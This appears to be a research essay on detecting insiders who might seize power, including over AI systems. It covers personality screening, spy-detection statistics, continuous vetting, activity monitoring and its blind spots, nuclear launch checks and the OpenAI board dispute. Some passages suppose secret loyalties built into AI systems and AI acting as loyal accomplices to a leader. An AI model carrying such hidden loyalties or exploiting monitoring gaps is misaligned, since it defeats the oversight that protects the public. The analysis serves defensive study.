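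As with any screen, the results are worse when the employer is looking for someone rarer. Suppose the employer wants to find the single worst person in the 1,000. At a correlation of .15, that person has about a 22% chance of scoring in the riskiest tenth, so only about one in 460 flagged applicants would be the right one. At .39, the chance rises to about half. Both figures assume that someone who would abuse great power is an extreme case of someone who steals stationery and skips shifts. If that is wrong, the correlation could be zero or negative.

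The review by Ones and colleagues gives defenders of the tests some support. Test scores had a correlation of .68 with misconduct in highly complex jobs, compared with about .4 in simpler ones. The researchers suggested that people in complex jobs have less supervision, and so more chances to misbehave. But they called this explanation speculation, and about two-thirds of their results couldn't be sorted by type of job.

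### The study of 203 managers

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, studied 203 managers and other professionals whom seven American companies had chosen for management training. Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each participant on the PCL-R using interviews, records and conversations with colleagues.

Eighty percent of the managers had almost no psychopathic traits, scoring between 0 and 3 out of 40. But eight (3.9%) reached 30, the usual research threshold for psychopathy. On an approximate conversion to a shorter version of the checklist, 5.9% had scores suggesting possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% in a sample of the general public.

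The companies also had ratings of up to 140 of the managers from their colleagues and bosses. Managers with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for communication (a correlation of .33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27). They got worse appraisals (−.41) and worse ratings for managing staff (−.49) and teamwork (−.71). Babiak and colleagues concluded that psychopathy was associated more with style than with substance.

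These correlations are strong, but there are reasons to doubt their size. Babiak scored the managers alone, although he discussed some of the scores with Hare, who devised the checklist. He had also talked to the managers' colleagues, so their complaints could have affected both his scores and the ratings. The way the companies chose managers for training may also have affected the correlations. A manager with poor appraisals presumably needed some other strength, such as charm, to be invited, so poor performance and charm could go together among those invited even if they don't among managers in general.

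The high scores come from very few people. The popular claim that psychopathy is three times as common among managers rests on a single study, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, which calls the wider evidence tentative.

### Why would a company promote such people?

Babiak's results show that a high score did little to hold managers back. They don't show that companies favour psychopathic managers, because scores had no relationship with rank. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors. Some companies regarded high scorers as future leaders despite bad appraisals from their bosses. Companies disciplined two high scorers during the study, but neither of the two people they dismissed for poor performance had scored high.

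Babiak and colleagues suggest that executives mistake the traits for leadership. Grandiosity looks like confidence, and manipulation like persuasion. Someone with no realistic goals can sound visionary, and a lack of remorse may pass for the toughness to make unpopular decisions. Executives also tend to pick future leaders by instinct, and a bad appraisal seldom changes their minds afterward. The companies already had ratings on file that they could have taken as a warning, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency already had reports about Ana Montes.

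Narcissists may rise simply because they promote themselves more. O'Boyle's team found that narcissism hurt performance more among people in authority, though the effect was small. A company may therefore discover the problem only after it has given someone power.

Promotion also makes the tests less useful, because it favours people who can control or hide these traits, as Zia-ul-Haq did if his humility was an act.

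### The proposal to screen for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that society should try to keep people with these traits out of powerful positions. They point out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and they worry about what such people could do with advanced AI. They propose developing measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate and could help screen heads of government and chief executives.

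Screening makes more sense for these positions than for a large workforce. If 20 people could do a job well, the organisation loses little by ruling out the two with the most worrying scores, even if both are harmless. A malevolent leader may also be much more dangerous than a careless one, because he might try to cause a catastrophe rather than just fail to prevent it.

No existing measure is good enough, which is a serious practical problem. O'Boyle and colleagues judged the current ones inadequate for hiring and suggested *conditional reasoning tests*, which look like ability tests but reveal how people interpret situations at work.

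The historical argument is also incomplete, because biographers usually judge a dictator's personality after learning of his crimes and rarely compare him with equally vain or ruthless leaders who killed nobody. Suppose 80% of leaders who commit atrocities have strong dark traits, but so do 30% of all other leaders. If one leader in 100 would commit an atrocity, strong dark traits would raise the chance only to about one in 38. That could still justify choosing a different candidate, but it would be poor grounds for removing someone from office.

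Anyone who controlled such a test could also use it against rivals, as some politicians tried to use the American loyalty programme against the left. A vague word like "malevolent" would make this easier.

80,000 Hours' career advice page *Risks from malevolent actors* says work on these risks may be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But 80,000 Hours recommends the field only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

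### The committed idealist

Malevolence is only one reason for seizing power. Forethought's list of motives also includes ideology and fear of catastrophe, and a person with either motive could have an ordinary personality. For example, an engineer who is modest, kind to colleagues and honest about her expenses might become convinced that her company's leaders will cause a disaster with AI, and decide that she must take control of the system herself.

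She would probably pass every test described here. She doesn't think she deserves special respect, so her narcissism score would be low. She dislikes manipulating people and expects to feel guilty about it, so she would look neither Machiavellian nor psychopathic. She would truthfully say on an integrity test that she disapproves of theft. She would score close to zero on the PCL-R, like most of Babiak's managers, and her colleagues would give her excellent ratings.

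She wouldn't need to lie on the tests. They measure how people usually behave, and her plan is an exception she makes for one cause. Her acquaintances might describe her much as Montes's did in 1980, as compassionate and very moral. A strong conscience could even make her more dangerous if she came to believe doing nothing would be wrong.

The tests might do better with someone whose conviction is partly vanity. A person who believes that only he can be trusted with a dangerous technology may also exaggerate his achievements and reject criticism, and a measure of narcissism could detect those traits. A. Q. Khan might have been such a person, though his colleagues in Amsterdam liked him.

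### Missing evidence from dangerous jobs

The police studies come closest to evidence from high-stakes work. In O'Boyle's review, 60 of the 146 samples on performance or misconduct came from law enforcement, compared with nine from the military and 11 from management. Police forces have screened applicants with clinical questionnaires, and many of the studies behind the weak result for psychopathy (.07) were of police officers. But these studies measured job performance and ordinary misconduct, as did those of other jobs.

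To check whether any of these tests detects dangerous ambition, researchers would have to test people as they entered powerful posts, keep the scores secret so that they didn't affect anyone's career, and wait to see who abused the post. Few employers would agree to this, just as the German army wouldn't agree to admit the recruits it now rejects. Even if researchers tested 10,000 people and one in 1,000 eventually committed a grave abuse, there would be only ten cases after decades of waiting, and the researchers might never learn about some of them.

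## How were such insiders caught, and would monitoring catch them sooner?

No test at hiring finds these people reliably, so governments and employers mostly have to catch them afterwards. In the American espionage cases, investigators did so mainly through surveillance and tips. Herbig lists the detection methods that open sources mention for the 209 people in PERSEREC's database, grouped by when each person began spying.

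| Method of detection | 1947–1979 (66 methods) | 1980–1989 (85 methods) | 1990–2015 (107 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 32% | 28% | 36% |
| Tip | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| Confession | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Offer for sale | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Other | 23% | 12% | 17% |

The percentages can count one person under several methods. If a tip led the FBI to follow someone and tap his phone, he appears under three headings. The latest group had only 67 people. If nobody appears twice under the same heading, surveillance helped catch 38 of them (57%) and tips helped catch 24 (36%).

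To protect their sources, authorities usually don't reveal how they caught a spy, and Herbig warns that what they do release may be vague or even doctored. She draws few conclusions from the changes over time, so the apparent decline in tips may not be real. She also doesn't break down the figures by motive.

Suspicious polygraph results fall under "other", which had 18 mentions in the latest group. That heading also covers video and internet monitoring, financial analysis of suspects, police searches during unrelated cases, documents captured in the Iraq War, and recipients who turned the spy in. The polygraph therefore accounts for at most 17% of the known methods and probably for much less. (A spy who broke down during an examination might appear under "confession" instead.)

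Cases rarely begin with surveillance, because no agency can follow everyone with a clearance. The FBI sent an undercover agent to Manuel Rocha because it already suspected him, and it found Ana Montes by searching for an unidentified Cuban agent. Herbig's figures probably reflect how investigators gathered proof more than what first made them suspicious.

Most of these methods also work because a spy has to deal with somebody else, whether by offering secrets for sale, telephoning a contact or going to a meeting. Since 1990, meetings in person have made up 57% of the known ways of handing over information, and at least ten of the latest group used hotel rooms, where the FBI often records its stings. Someone who wants power at home needs no foreign buyer, so nobody abroad can betray him. He may need accomplices, who could inform on him, as informers did in several coup plots that were exposed.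 But AI systems might one day replace some of these accomplices.

### Continuous vetting

Under the old American system, agencies reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years. If someone went bankrupt at a random time between reinvestigations, his agency would learn of it two and a half years later on average, unless somebody reported it first. The government has been replacing this system with *continuous vetting*, which automatically and repeatedly checks records on people who already hold access. The Pentagon said in 2021 that it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce. The checks cover criminal, terrorism and financial records, among others, and an analyst reviews the alerts.

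Results from an early version show why automation appeals to security officials. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether serious events that the Defense Department already had on file, mostly from 2014 to 2017, had matching reports in its personnel security system. Between 65% and 99% of the events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and the time allowed for reporting it. Reports were missing for 91% to 98% of positive drug tests and for 86% to 93% of the arrests that the automated checks had found.

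The researchers matched reports by subject and timing, so some of the missing ones may exist under a different heading or date. Even so, the gap is so wide that computers evidently find many things people don't report. The researchers recommended feeding such records straight into the security system, so that nobody has to decide whether to report them.

These records are much less useful for finding people who act from conviction or ambition. The early version checked for arrests, warrants and protection orders. Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that many things people must report, such as a foreign roommate or misuse of a computer system, appeared in none of the department's databases. No database records whether people believe that their government is unjust or that they should run it. Personnel files do record an ambitious officer's promotion, but as a success rather than a warning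 sign.

Financial records are somewhat more useful, because debt is common among spies. But of the 50 people in Herbig's latest group for whom payment is known, 34 received nothing. Their bank statements would have shown no income from spying, however often a computer checked them. Across all periods, about half of the unpaid spies received nothing because the authorities intercepted them before they were paid, so this doesn't mean most of them intended to work for free.

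Public social media posts are more likely to reveal beliefs, and American investigators are allowed to review them within limits. But reviewing them raises the problems of screening for opinions again, and it misses anyone who posts under a false name. Matthew Gebert, for example, used one when he appeared on podcasts.

Continuous vetting shortens the delay between a recorded event and its discovery. For someone like Aldrich Ames, who came into a lot of money, that could save years. It would probably not have helped against Montes, whose finances were in order.

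### What colleagues notice, and why they stay silent

Colleagues can see things that databases don't record. The US Defense Department has required supervisors to report security concerns since at least 1979 and co-workers since 1987, but Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) found in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* that very few do. Their study drew on earlier PERSEREC research, interviews with 45 security and other managers at 20 agencies, and focus groups with supervisors and employees.

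One of the earlier studies covered 4,721 reinvestigations at four agencies. In the Defense Department's cases, 3% of supervisors and 1% of co-workers gave investigators any relevant information, compared with 16% of former spouses. Most people under review presumably had nothing worth reporting, so the low figures don't prove that colleagues were hiding something. Former spouses know more about a person's private life and have less reason to keep quiet about it, but investigators interviewed them in very few cases.

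A study of 864 people who lost their clearances is more informative, because every case involved a real concern. Supervisors supplied 13% of the relevant information in military cases and about 5% in civilian and contractor cases. Co-workers supplied about 1% or less.

People in the focus groups said they stayed silent because they feared that reporting would hurt a colleague or themselves, and because the rules were too vague for them to know what to report. They often couldn't see what a colleague's drinking or marriage had to do with national security. But they said they would report a real threat. One supervisor insisted that "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security" when it was really important.

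Co-workers saw warning signs in two navy spy cases but reported them in only one. Jonathan Pollard, an analyst who spied for Israel, asked for so many Top Secret documents that logging them burdened the clerk. His supervisor thought him a bad employee but did not suspect spying until a co-worker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of secret material out of the building late one Friday and get into a car with his wife. The report led to Pollard's arrest. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a spy ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without permission and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and nobody reported him.

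Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended requiring staff to report a short list of serious acts, and leaving drinking, debt and family trouble to supervisors and counsellors. This would suit finding insiders who act from conviction, because carrying documents out of a building looks the same whatever the motive. The drawback is that staff would not have to report signs that an insider was in distress. Jeffrey Carney, another convicted spy, said from prison that he might have stopped, at least for a while, if somebody had told his supervisor that he had a problem.

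Clearer rules may not be enough. *Economic Espionage*, an experiment by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more obvious than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. These messages came from strangers, and employees may well be less likely to report a popular colleague, though the experiment didn't test that.

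Later research has not settled how to improve co-worker reporting. Experts whom PERSEREC (2019) consulted suggested clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and holding people accountable for failing to report. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people at 16 financial firms, say there is little evidence that co-worker reporting works at all.

### Hasan and Teixeira

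Nidal Hasan's colleagues saw nearly all the important warning signs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Senators criticize FBI and Pentagon in Ft. Hood shooting case* (2011), the army psychiatrist gave a class presentation supporting violent extremism and warned that Muslim Americans in the armed forces "could be prone to fratricide". An instructor and a colleague each called him a "ticking time bomb". His superiors did not discipline him, and his evaluation described his preoccupation with violent extremism as praiseworthy research.

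Separately, an FBI-led task force had emails between Hasan and a foreign extremist, reportedly the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. Bunn and Sagan quote the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that stopping an officer known to be in touch with such a man "was not asking the impossible". The two senators who led an inquiry announced in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *"Ticking Time Bomb" Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented* that the authorities could have stopped Hasan.

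They were probably right about Hasan, because his statements and emails together were far more unusual than either alone. More monitoring would have added to the information the army and the FBI already had but weren't using. Giving someone the job of putting that information together, and the authority to act on it, would have been more useful.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret intelligence with a group on Discord, an online chat service, until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. His unit saw his behavior but had much less reason to consider his beliefs. He seems to have wanted to inform and impress his online friends, so his case is weak evidence about people who act for a cause. But the way he looked for material would have been a warning sign whatever his purpose.

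By most accounts, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need, and supervisors told him to stop in September and October 2022. He carried on. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that the Air Force Inspector General concluded that members of the unit had failed to act properly on his "intelligence-seeking activities", but found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing anything on. WBUR (2023) adds that several officials had intentionally failed to take required action, and that the Air Force disciplined 15 people.

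If the unit had reported Teixeira in the autumn, security staff could have restricted his access about six months before his arrest. They would only have needed to know that he kept looking at material outside his job after an order to stop, without knowing about Discord or understanding his motives. The Inspector General's findings also cast doubt on what the supervisor in the focus group said, because some people around Teixeira apparently understood what they were supposed to do and chose not to do it.

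### Snowden and activity monitoring

Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, gave journalists many classified documents in 2013. He said he did so because the agency's surveillance violated people's rights. He had kept his clearance after a reinvestigation two years earlier, although officials later criticised that check as incomplete.

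Snowden's use of the network offered the best chance of catching him. According to press reports from the time, he used automated software to collect more files than any administrator needed, at a site where the NSA had not yet installed its newer monitoring tools. Administrators have to move files and enter other people's systems, so any single action might have looked like maintenance, but the volume was harder to explain. A monitoring system could have flagged it without anyone asking about his views on privacy or the Constitution. The NSA's director later announced a two-person rule to prevent administrators from doing certain things alone.

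*Activity monitoring* software records what people do on an employer's systems, such as logging in, searching, opening files, copying and printing. It compares this activity with the rules, the person's own past behaviour, or what colleagues in the same job do. It is good at detecting bulk copying, sudden changes of habit and searches unrelated to someone's work.

Because offenders are rare, monitoring, like other methods of detection, can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that each of 5,000 employees has a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm on any working day. The software would produce about five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. If there were also five abusers, and four of them each set off one alarm that year, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine.

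However, these alarms are much easier to follow up than a failed polygraph, for which the National Research Council's committee could not find a quick second test. An analyst can look at which files the employee copied and ask his manager whether he needed them. At half an hour each, the year's alarms would take about 630 hours, roughly a third of one analyst's working year.

Activity monitoring is much weaker against insiders who search only for material their jobs cover, as Montes did. Spies can also memorize information, which leaves no record of copying. Memory accounted for 5% of the known ways spies carried information in Herbig's earliest group and 14% in the latest, while electronic files rose from 3% to 28%.

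A senior person may not need to copy anything. If a chief executive tells staff to give his office sole use of a powerful AI system, the log will record the instruction accurately, but the software has no basis for flagging an order that he is entitled to give. Somebody would have to judge from his authority and purpose whether the order was proper. The people who run the monitoring are also insiders. Nathan Laatsch, for example, worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division.

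### Does trouble at work come first?

In one study of computer sabotage, an often-quoted 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. If this holds generally, employers could wait for such events and then watch the people affected more closely.

The figure's usefulness depends on how many harmless employees also have bad events. If 30% of all staff had one in the past year, a bad event would roughly triple the odds that someone is a saboteur, from 1:999 to about 1:326. That evidence is too weak to justify accusing anybody, but it is a good reason to cancel departing employees' passwords promptly, which takes little effort and harms nobody.

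The finding doesn't even apply well to spies. PERSEREC recorded conflict, at work or in private life, as the trigger in only 8% of its cases. That figure is a minimum, and the two studies may have counted different things, but the difference is very large. Much of it may arise because sabotage hurts the employer and so attracts people who are angry with it. A spy usually wants to keep his job, and someone who means to take control of an AI system wants the system to keep working.

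An employer that monitored only the 30% of staff who had recently had a bad event would be watching 92% of the saboteurs in the study. But if contented insiders have setbacks as often as everybody else, it would be watching only 30% of them, and it might feel safer about the unmonitored staff than it should.

People who act from conviction can have grievances too. A U.S. House committee wrote in 2016 that Snowden began mass downloading about two weeks after he was reprimanded over a quarrel with managers, though his defenders reject its portrait of him as a disgruntled employee. An engineer who loses an argument about the safety of an AI system might likewise decide that her company can't be trusted. Her manager could reasonably treat the lost argument as a bad event at work. But engineers often lose arguments, and if an employer monitored everyone who raised a safety concern, employees would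 soon raise fewer concerns.

### Judging minds and judging acts

The methods differ in how much they depend on knowing what a person thinks:

| Method | What it has to detect | A composed insider who stays within his authority |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs and loyalty interviews | Beliefs, intentions or concealed acts | May pass, especially before he has done anything |
| Colleagues' reports of opinions | Beliefs he has voiced | Escapes if he keeps quiet |
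| Continuous vetting | Events in official and financial records | Usually leaves no relevant event |
| Colleagues' reports of rule-breaking | Acts that others can see | Escapes until he breaks a rule |
| Activity monitoring | Unusual use of systems | Escapes if his use fits his job |
| Undercover approaches | His response to an offer | May reveal himself, if someone already suspects him |
| Two-person rules | An attempt to act alone | Needs another person's consent, whatever his motive |

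An undercover approach gets an insider to act on his intention, as when Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park for an FBI agent. It works on spies because they expect to hear from a foreign service. Investigators would find it much harder to invent a convincing offer for an executive who plans to use his own company's systems and trusts nobody else.

Methods based on what people do have a large advantage over other methods because they apply equally to an idealist, a thief and a careless employee. They also avoid most of the legal problems of investigating beliefs. But they depend on rules that distinguish misuse from ordinary work. Teixeira's searches stood out because his job didn't require them. If an organisation lets one person change its most important systems on his own authority, there may be no violation to detect.

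Monitoring also can't detect anything until the person does something, so its value depends on how much harm the first visible act causes. It could have interrupted Snowden's copying before he finished. A plan to build a secret loyalty into several generations of AI systems would also involve many separate acts, any of which might reveal it. But if a commander behaves correctly for twenty years and then sends his tanks to the palace, there is nothing to detect beforehand.

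## Who screens the leaders, and could screening remove those who would resist?

Vetting and reliability programmes mostly cover subordinates. Elected leaders don't go through them, and a company's founder often controls the people who would screen him. Leaders can also use screening to remove people who might refuse an improper order, and the US Air Force may have done so in the 1970s.

### The president and the launch order

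An American president needs no security clearance, because access to secrets comes with the office. The Defense Department's reliability manual applies only to organisations within the department, so the reliability programme covers the officers who turn the launch keys but not the president who orders them to do it. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, suggests that the programme's criteria, such as emotional stability and sound judgement, would also suit people at the top, but as far as he can tell, nobody applies them there. The manual also leaves a smaller gap lower down, since the senior official who reviews decertifications need not be in the programme.

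The launch procedure has far more checks at the bottom than at the top. In a missile bunker, two officers each decode the order, confirm it with each other and turn their keys at the same time, so neither can launch alone. The president can give the order without anyone else's agreement. Under Air Force doctrine from 2015, the order goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders and then the crews.

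Wellerstein once thought the secretary of defence might have a necessary role, as a 1974 directive had suggested. He changed his mind after reading the newer doctrine and hearing from William Perry, who held the post under President Clinton. Perry said on Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that nobody has the right to countermand the president, even if everyone in the room thinks he is wrong.

There are serious reasons for this arrangement. If enemy missiles were on their way, the president would have about six or seven minutes to decide how to respond. Presidential control also began partly as a check on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week and ordered the army not to drop it without his permission. The president is the only elected person in the chain, and an official who could fail him on a reliability review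 could in effect overturn an election based on an unreliable test.

Congress can impeach a president, and the vice-president and cabinet can declare him unable to serve, but neither is likely to happen within minutes. The remaining possibility is that somebody disobeys. The Washington Post's *Our Best Hope Against Nuclear War* (2017) reported legal experts' view that a defence secretary would have to carry out a lawful order or resign, and that the president could fire one who refused. Wellerstein expects that officers would find some way to avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order, but doubts they would stop a merely reckless one that arrived in the correct format.

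Defence secretary James Schlesinger may have tried to add a check in 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and close to losing office. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he reportedly sent word that anyone who received unusual orders from Nixon should consult him first. If he did, he may have made the world safer. But he would also have given himself a place in the chain of command that nobody had granted him, and an outsider would have had to know his motives to distinguish him from a plotter.

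Companies have a stronger formal check, because a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive. But shareholders elect the board, so a founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can choose the directors who supervise him. Even where no founder has a majority, the head of security usually reports to the chief executive, directly or through one other executive, and would be vetting a superior.

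### Harold Hering

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, but when the class discussed a pre-emptive strike, he noticed that nobody had explained what would stop a president from ordering one irrationally. He asked the instructor after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

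Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience". He would have to place blind faith in one man's judgement, which health, personality or politics might affect. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation. Officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no "need to know" the answer. According to Radiolab, a military judge offered to tear up the question so everyone could forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer.

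Hering volunteered his doubts, so the reliability rules didn't uncover them, but they helped end his career. He asked for a different assignment. Instead, by his account, the Air Force withheld his promotion, took him off flying, permanently disqualified him from the Human Reliability Program (the Air Force's name for its screening at the time) and withdrew his Top Secret clearance. He told Radiolab that nobody's career could survive the last two. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and he had to retire in 1975 after exhausting his appeals.

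General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, gave a different account. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn the keys but had attached a condition each time, such as that he thought the order was legal or was convinced that a launch was morally necessary. Hering called this false and said he had only wanted to know that some check on the president existed.

The disagreement matters because an officer who wants to know somebody has checked the order is easier to rely on than one who means to judge every launch himself. Most public information about the case comes from Hering and writers who admire him, so Dougherty's version deserves some weight.

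The Air Force also had a reason to worry about either kind of officer. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States will respond. A crew known to have doubts could weaken that belief.

### Removing people who would refuse

An earlier case shows more clearly how the programme treated moral objections, because it reached a federal appeals court. The court's opinion, *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (Bazelon, 1977), describes John VanderMolen, an intelligence officer with excellent reports whom the Air Force sent on a missile course in 1970. In the first few days, an instructor told the class that anyone with qualms should speak up, so that nobody wasted time on training. VanderMolen spoke up, having just learned that American strategy might involve destroying large population centres and that launch officers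 would not know their targets.

A colonel assured VanderMolen that leaving the course would not harm his career, except that he could no longer handle nuclear weapons. A faculty board then removed him under the Human Reliability Program and recommended sending him back to intelligence work. This was sensible, because the board recorded that he could not take part in releasing nuclear weapons. But the Air Force then cancelled his promotion, citing the disqualification and his beliefs. An officer recommended discharging him for a "defective attitude", and he was out of the service by February 1971.

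The programme's manual stated that disqualification was "not of itself cause for punitive measures". The court held that using a disqualification to deny a promotion broke that rule. It also found the discharge illegal, because it rested largely on a faculty board that had given VanderMolen no lawyer, no chance to call witnesses and no transcript. The transcript mattered because he said he had objected only to using the weapons on civilians, while the board's summary recorded a much wider objection. The court ordered his reinstatement and back pay. One of the three judges dissented, and the court did not decide whether the Constitution protected him.

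A lieutenant colonel testified that such concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training (U.S. Claims Court, 1989). If the Air Force punished the few who voiced them, it taught the others to keep quiet. Such silence is particularly damaging in a reliability programme, which depends on people reporting their own problems.

Suppose ten of 100 launch officers would refuse a plainly unlawful order, and six of those ten voice doubts during training. Nine of the 90 who would obey also voice doubts. If the Air Force removes everyone who voices doubts, it keeps 85 officers, only four of whom would refuse. The chance that a crew of two includes at least one officer who would refuse falls from 19% to 9%.

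This safeguard was never very strong in the missile force, because one crew's refusal doesn't necessarily prevent a launch. Two "launch votes" from different crews are enough to fire a squadron's missiles. Refusal matters much more in a coup, which needs many people to obey or at least stand aside. An army or police force that had removed people like Hering would be easier to use against the constitution, even though every remaining member had passed a reliability review.

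The current rules don't forbid questions, but they could still lead to a similar outcome. Under *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, members must show a "positive attitude" toward nuclear weapons as well as sound judgement. Many people would think Hering's question showed sound judgement, but an official could treat it as evidence of a bad attitude.

A test for strong convictions might exclude people who would refuse an order on principle along with ideologically motivated insiders, since both put a conviction above their instructions. But an officer who wrongly refuses to act can usually do less harm than one who wrongly acts, though a refusal during a real attack could be disastrous. Two-person rules take advantage of this difference by requiring both people to agree before an action goes ahead, so either can stop it. An organisation with such a rule has less reason to fear people with strong principles.

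### Why rulers prefer loyalty to ability

The Air Force punished Hering openly. A ruler can get a similar result more quietly through his appointments. In 2011 the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of why dictators choose loyal but mediocre advisers over able ones who would govern better.

In the model, a dictator hires a vizier, or chief adviser, knowing that an enemy may try to overthrow him. The vizier can defend the dictator or change sides, whichever serves his own interests. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy is likely to win. The dictator has trouble keeping the vizier loyal, because the vizier must trust him to pay any promised reward, and the dictator can punish betrayal only if he survives it.

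Suppose three in ten of a dictator's enemies are strong enough to win with his vizier's help, and the vizier gains from changing sides only if the enemy has a better than even chance. A vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones sees a 30% chance of success every time, so he stays loyal. One who can always tell betrays the dictator in exactly the three cases where the enemy would win. The dictator is safer with the worse adviser, even though the two men are equally honourable.

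Egorov and Sonin's main result is that dictators therefore give up competence to get loyalty, and that weak and vulnerable ones do so most. They offer this as one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

A personality test couldn't distinguish between the two viziers, because they differ only in ability. The incompetent one would also look loyal for years, until somebody showed him that a plot was bound to succeed. This may help to explain why rulers misjudge obedient subordinates such as Zia, or the appointees who turned on Gorbachev in August 1991, though those men also had grievances and beliefs of their own. The model leaves out people like Hering, who might refuse an order even when obeying would benefit them. (AI systems loyal only to a leader would remove the dictator's trade-off, since they could be both able and obedient.)

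### Loyalty questions in US agencies since 2025

Recent disputes in Washington concern whether officials are screening for security or for loyalty to particular leaders. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the FBI had greatly increased its use of polygraphs, and that examiners had asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to comment, citing personnel matters.

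Agencies have good reason to investigate leaks. But many people criticise their boss without disclosing anything, even if a director could argue that staff who disparage him are more likely to leak.

A polygraph would also be much better at finding critics than spies, because spies are far rarer, so a leader might find it useful for identifying critics. If 30% of employees had criticised the director, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be right about 77% of the people it flagged. When used to look for spies, the same test would be right about less than 1% of the people it flagged.

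The hiring dispute was over an essay question that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies in May 2025 to give most applicants. Applicants were to explain how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and to name one or two that mattered to them. Critics called this a loyalty test. The office replied that applicants could skip the question and that agencies must not use the answers as an ideological test. Unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question violated freedom of speech.

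The question is defensible for political appointees, whom a president chooses to carry out his policies, but harder to justify for a nurse or an accountant, whose job stays the same under a new president. An applicant who wants the job also knows what to write, as in the 1947 loyalty programme.

Politico reported in December 2025 that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Madhu Gottumukkala, had failed a polygraph that summer after seeking access to highly restricted intelligence. His department suspended at least six career employees over the test, saying that it was unsanctioned and that staff had misled the agency's new leadership about the need for it.

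The employees lost their posts, at least for a time, either because they had improperly used a security test against their boss, as the department claimed, or because they had applied an ordinary rule to him, as they claimed. Gottumukkala may well have been trustworthy despite the result. But his own department was deciding who was at fault, and staff elsewhere could reasonably conclude that testing a superior was risky.

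### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was unusually independent because it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors could not vote its members out. Altman still returned to the job within five days.

More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Most of the old board then left as part of the agreement for Altman's return.

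The two sides still disagree about whether the dismissal was justified. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board's leaders disputed her account, saying ChatGPT had been a research release built on a model that was already available. Soon after the dismissal, an OpenAI executive had told staff that it followed a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. Altman later said he should have handled a dispute with one director more carefully.

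The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority and had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined under the deal that brought him back, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent the review was.

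The episode is good evidence that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last. Employees and investors could put enough pressure on the board to reverse its decision, whether or not the directors' doubts were correct. Employees had money at stake because a planned share sale depended on the company's survival, though many may sincerely have thought the board was wrong.

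Altman's case is weaker evidence that no board could succeed. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The directors also gave the public few specifics. A board that had investigated first and prepared a successor might have kept more support, although a longer inquiry would have given Altman time to organise against the board.

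### Making the vetting independent

A leader shouldn't appoint the people who vet him, or control their pay and careers. In a company, outside directors or a regulator could choose the vetting body. A legislature and courts could share the job of appointing those who vet senior officials.

A screening body independent enough to remove a leader could also seize power itself, as the head of the KGB tried to do in 1991. It would be safer to let the body suspend someone's access to particular systems and leave dismissal to others.

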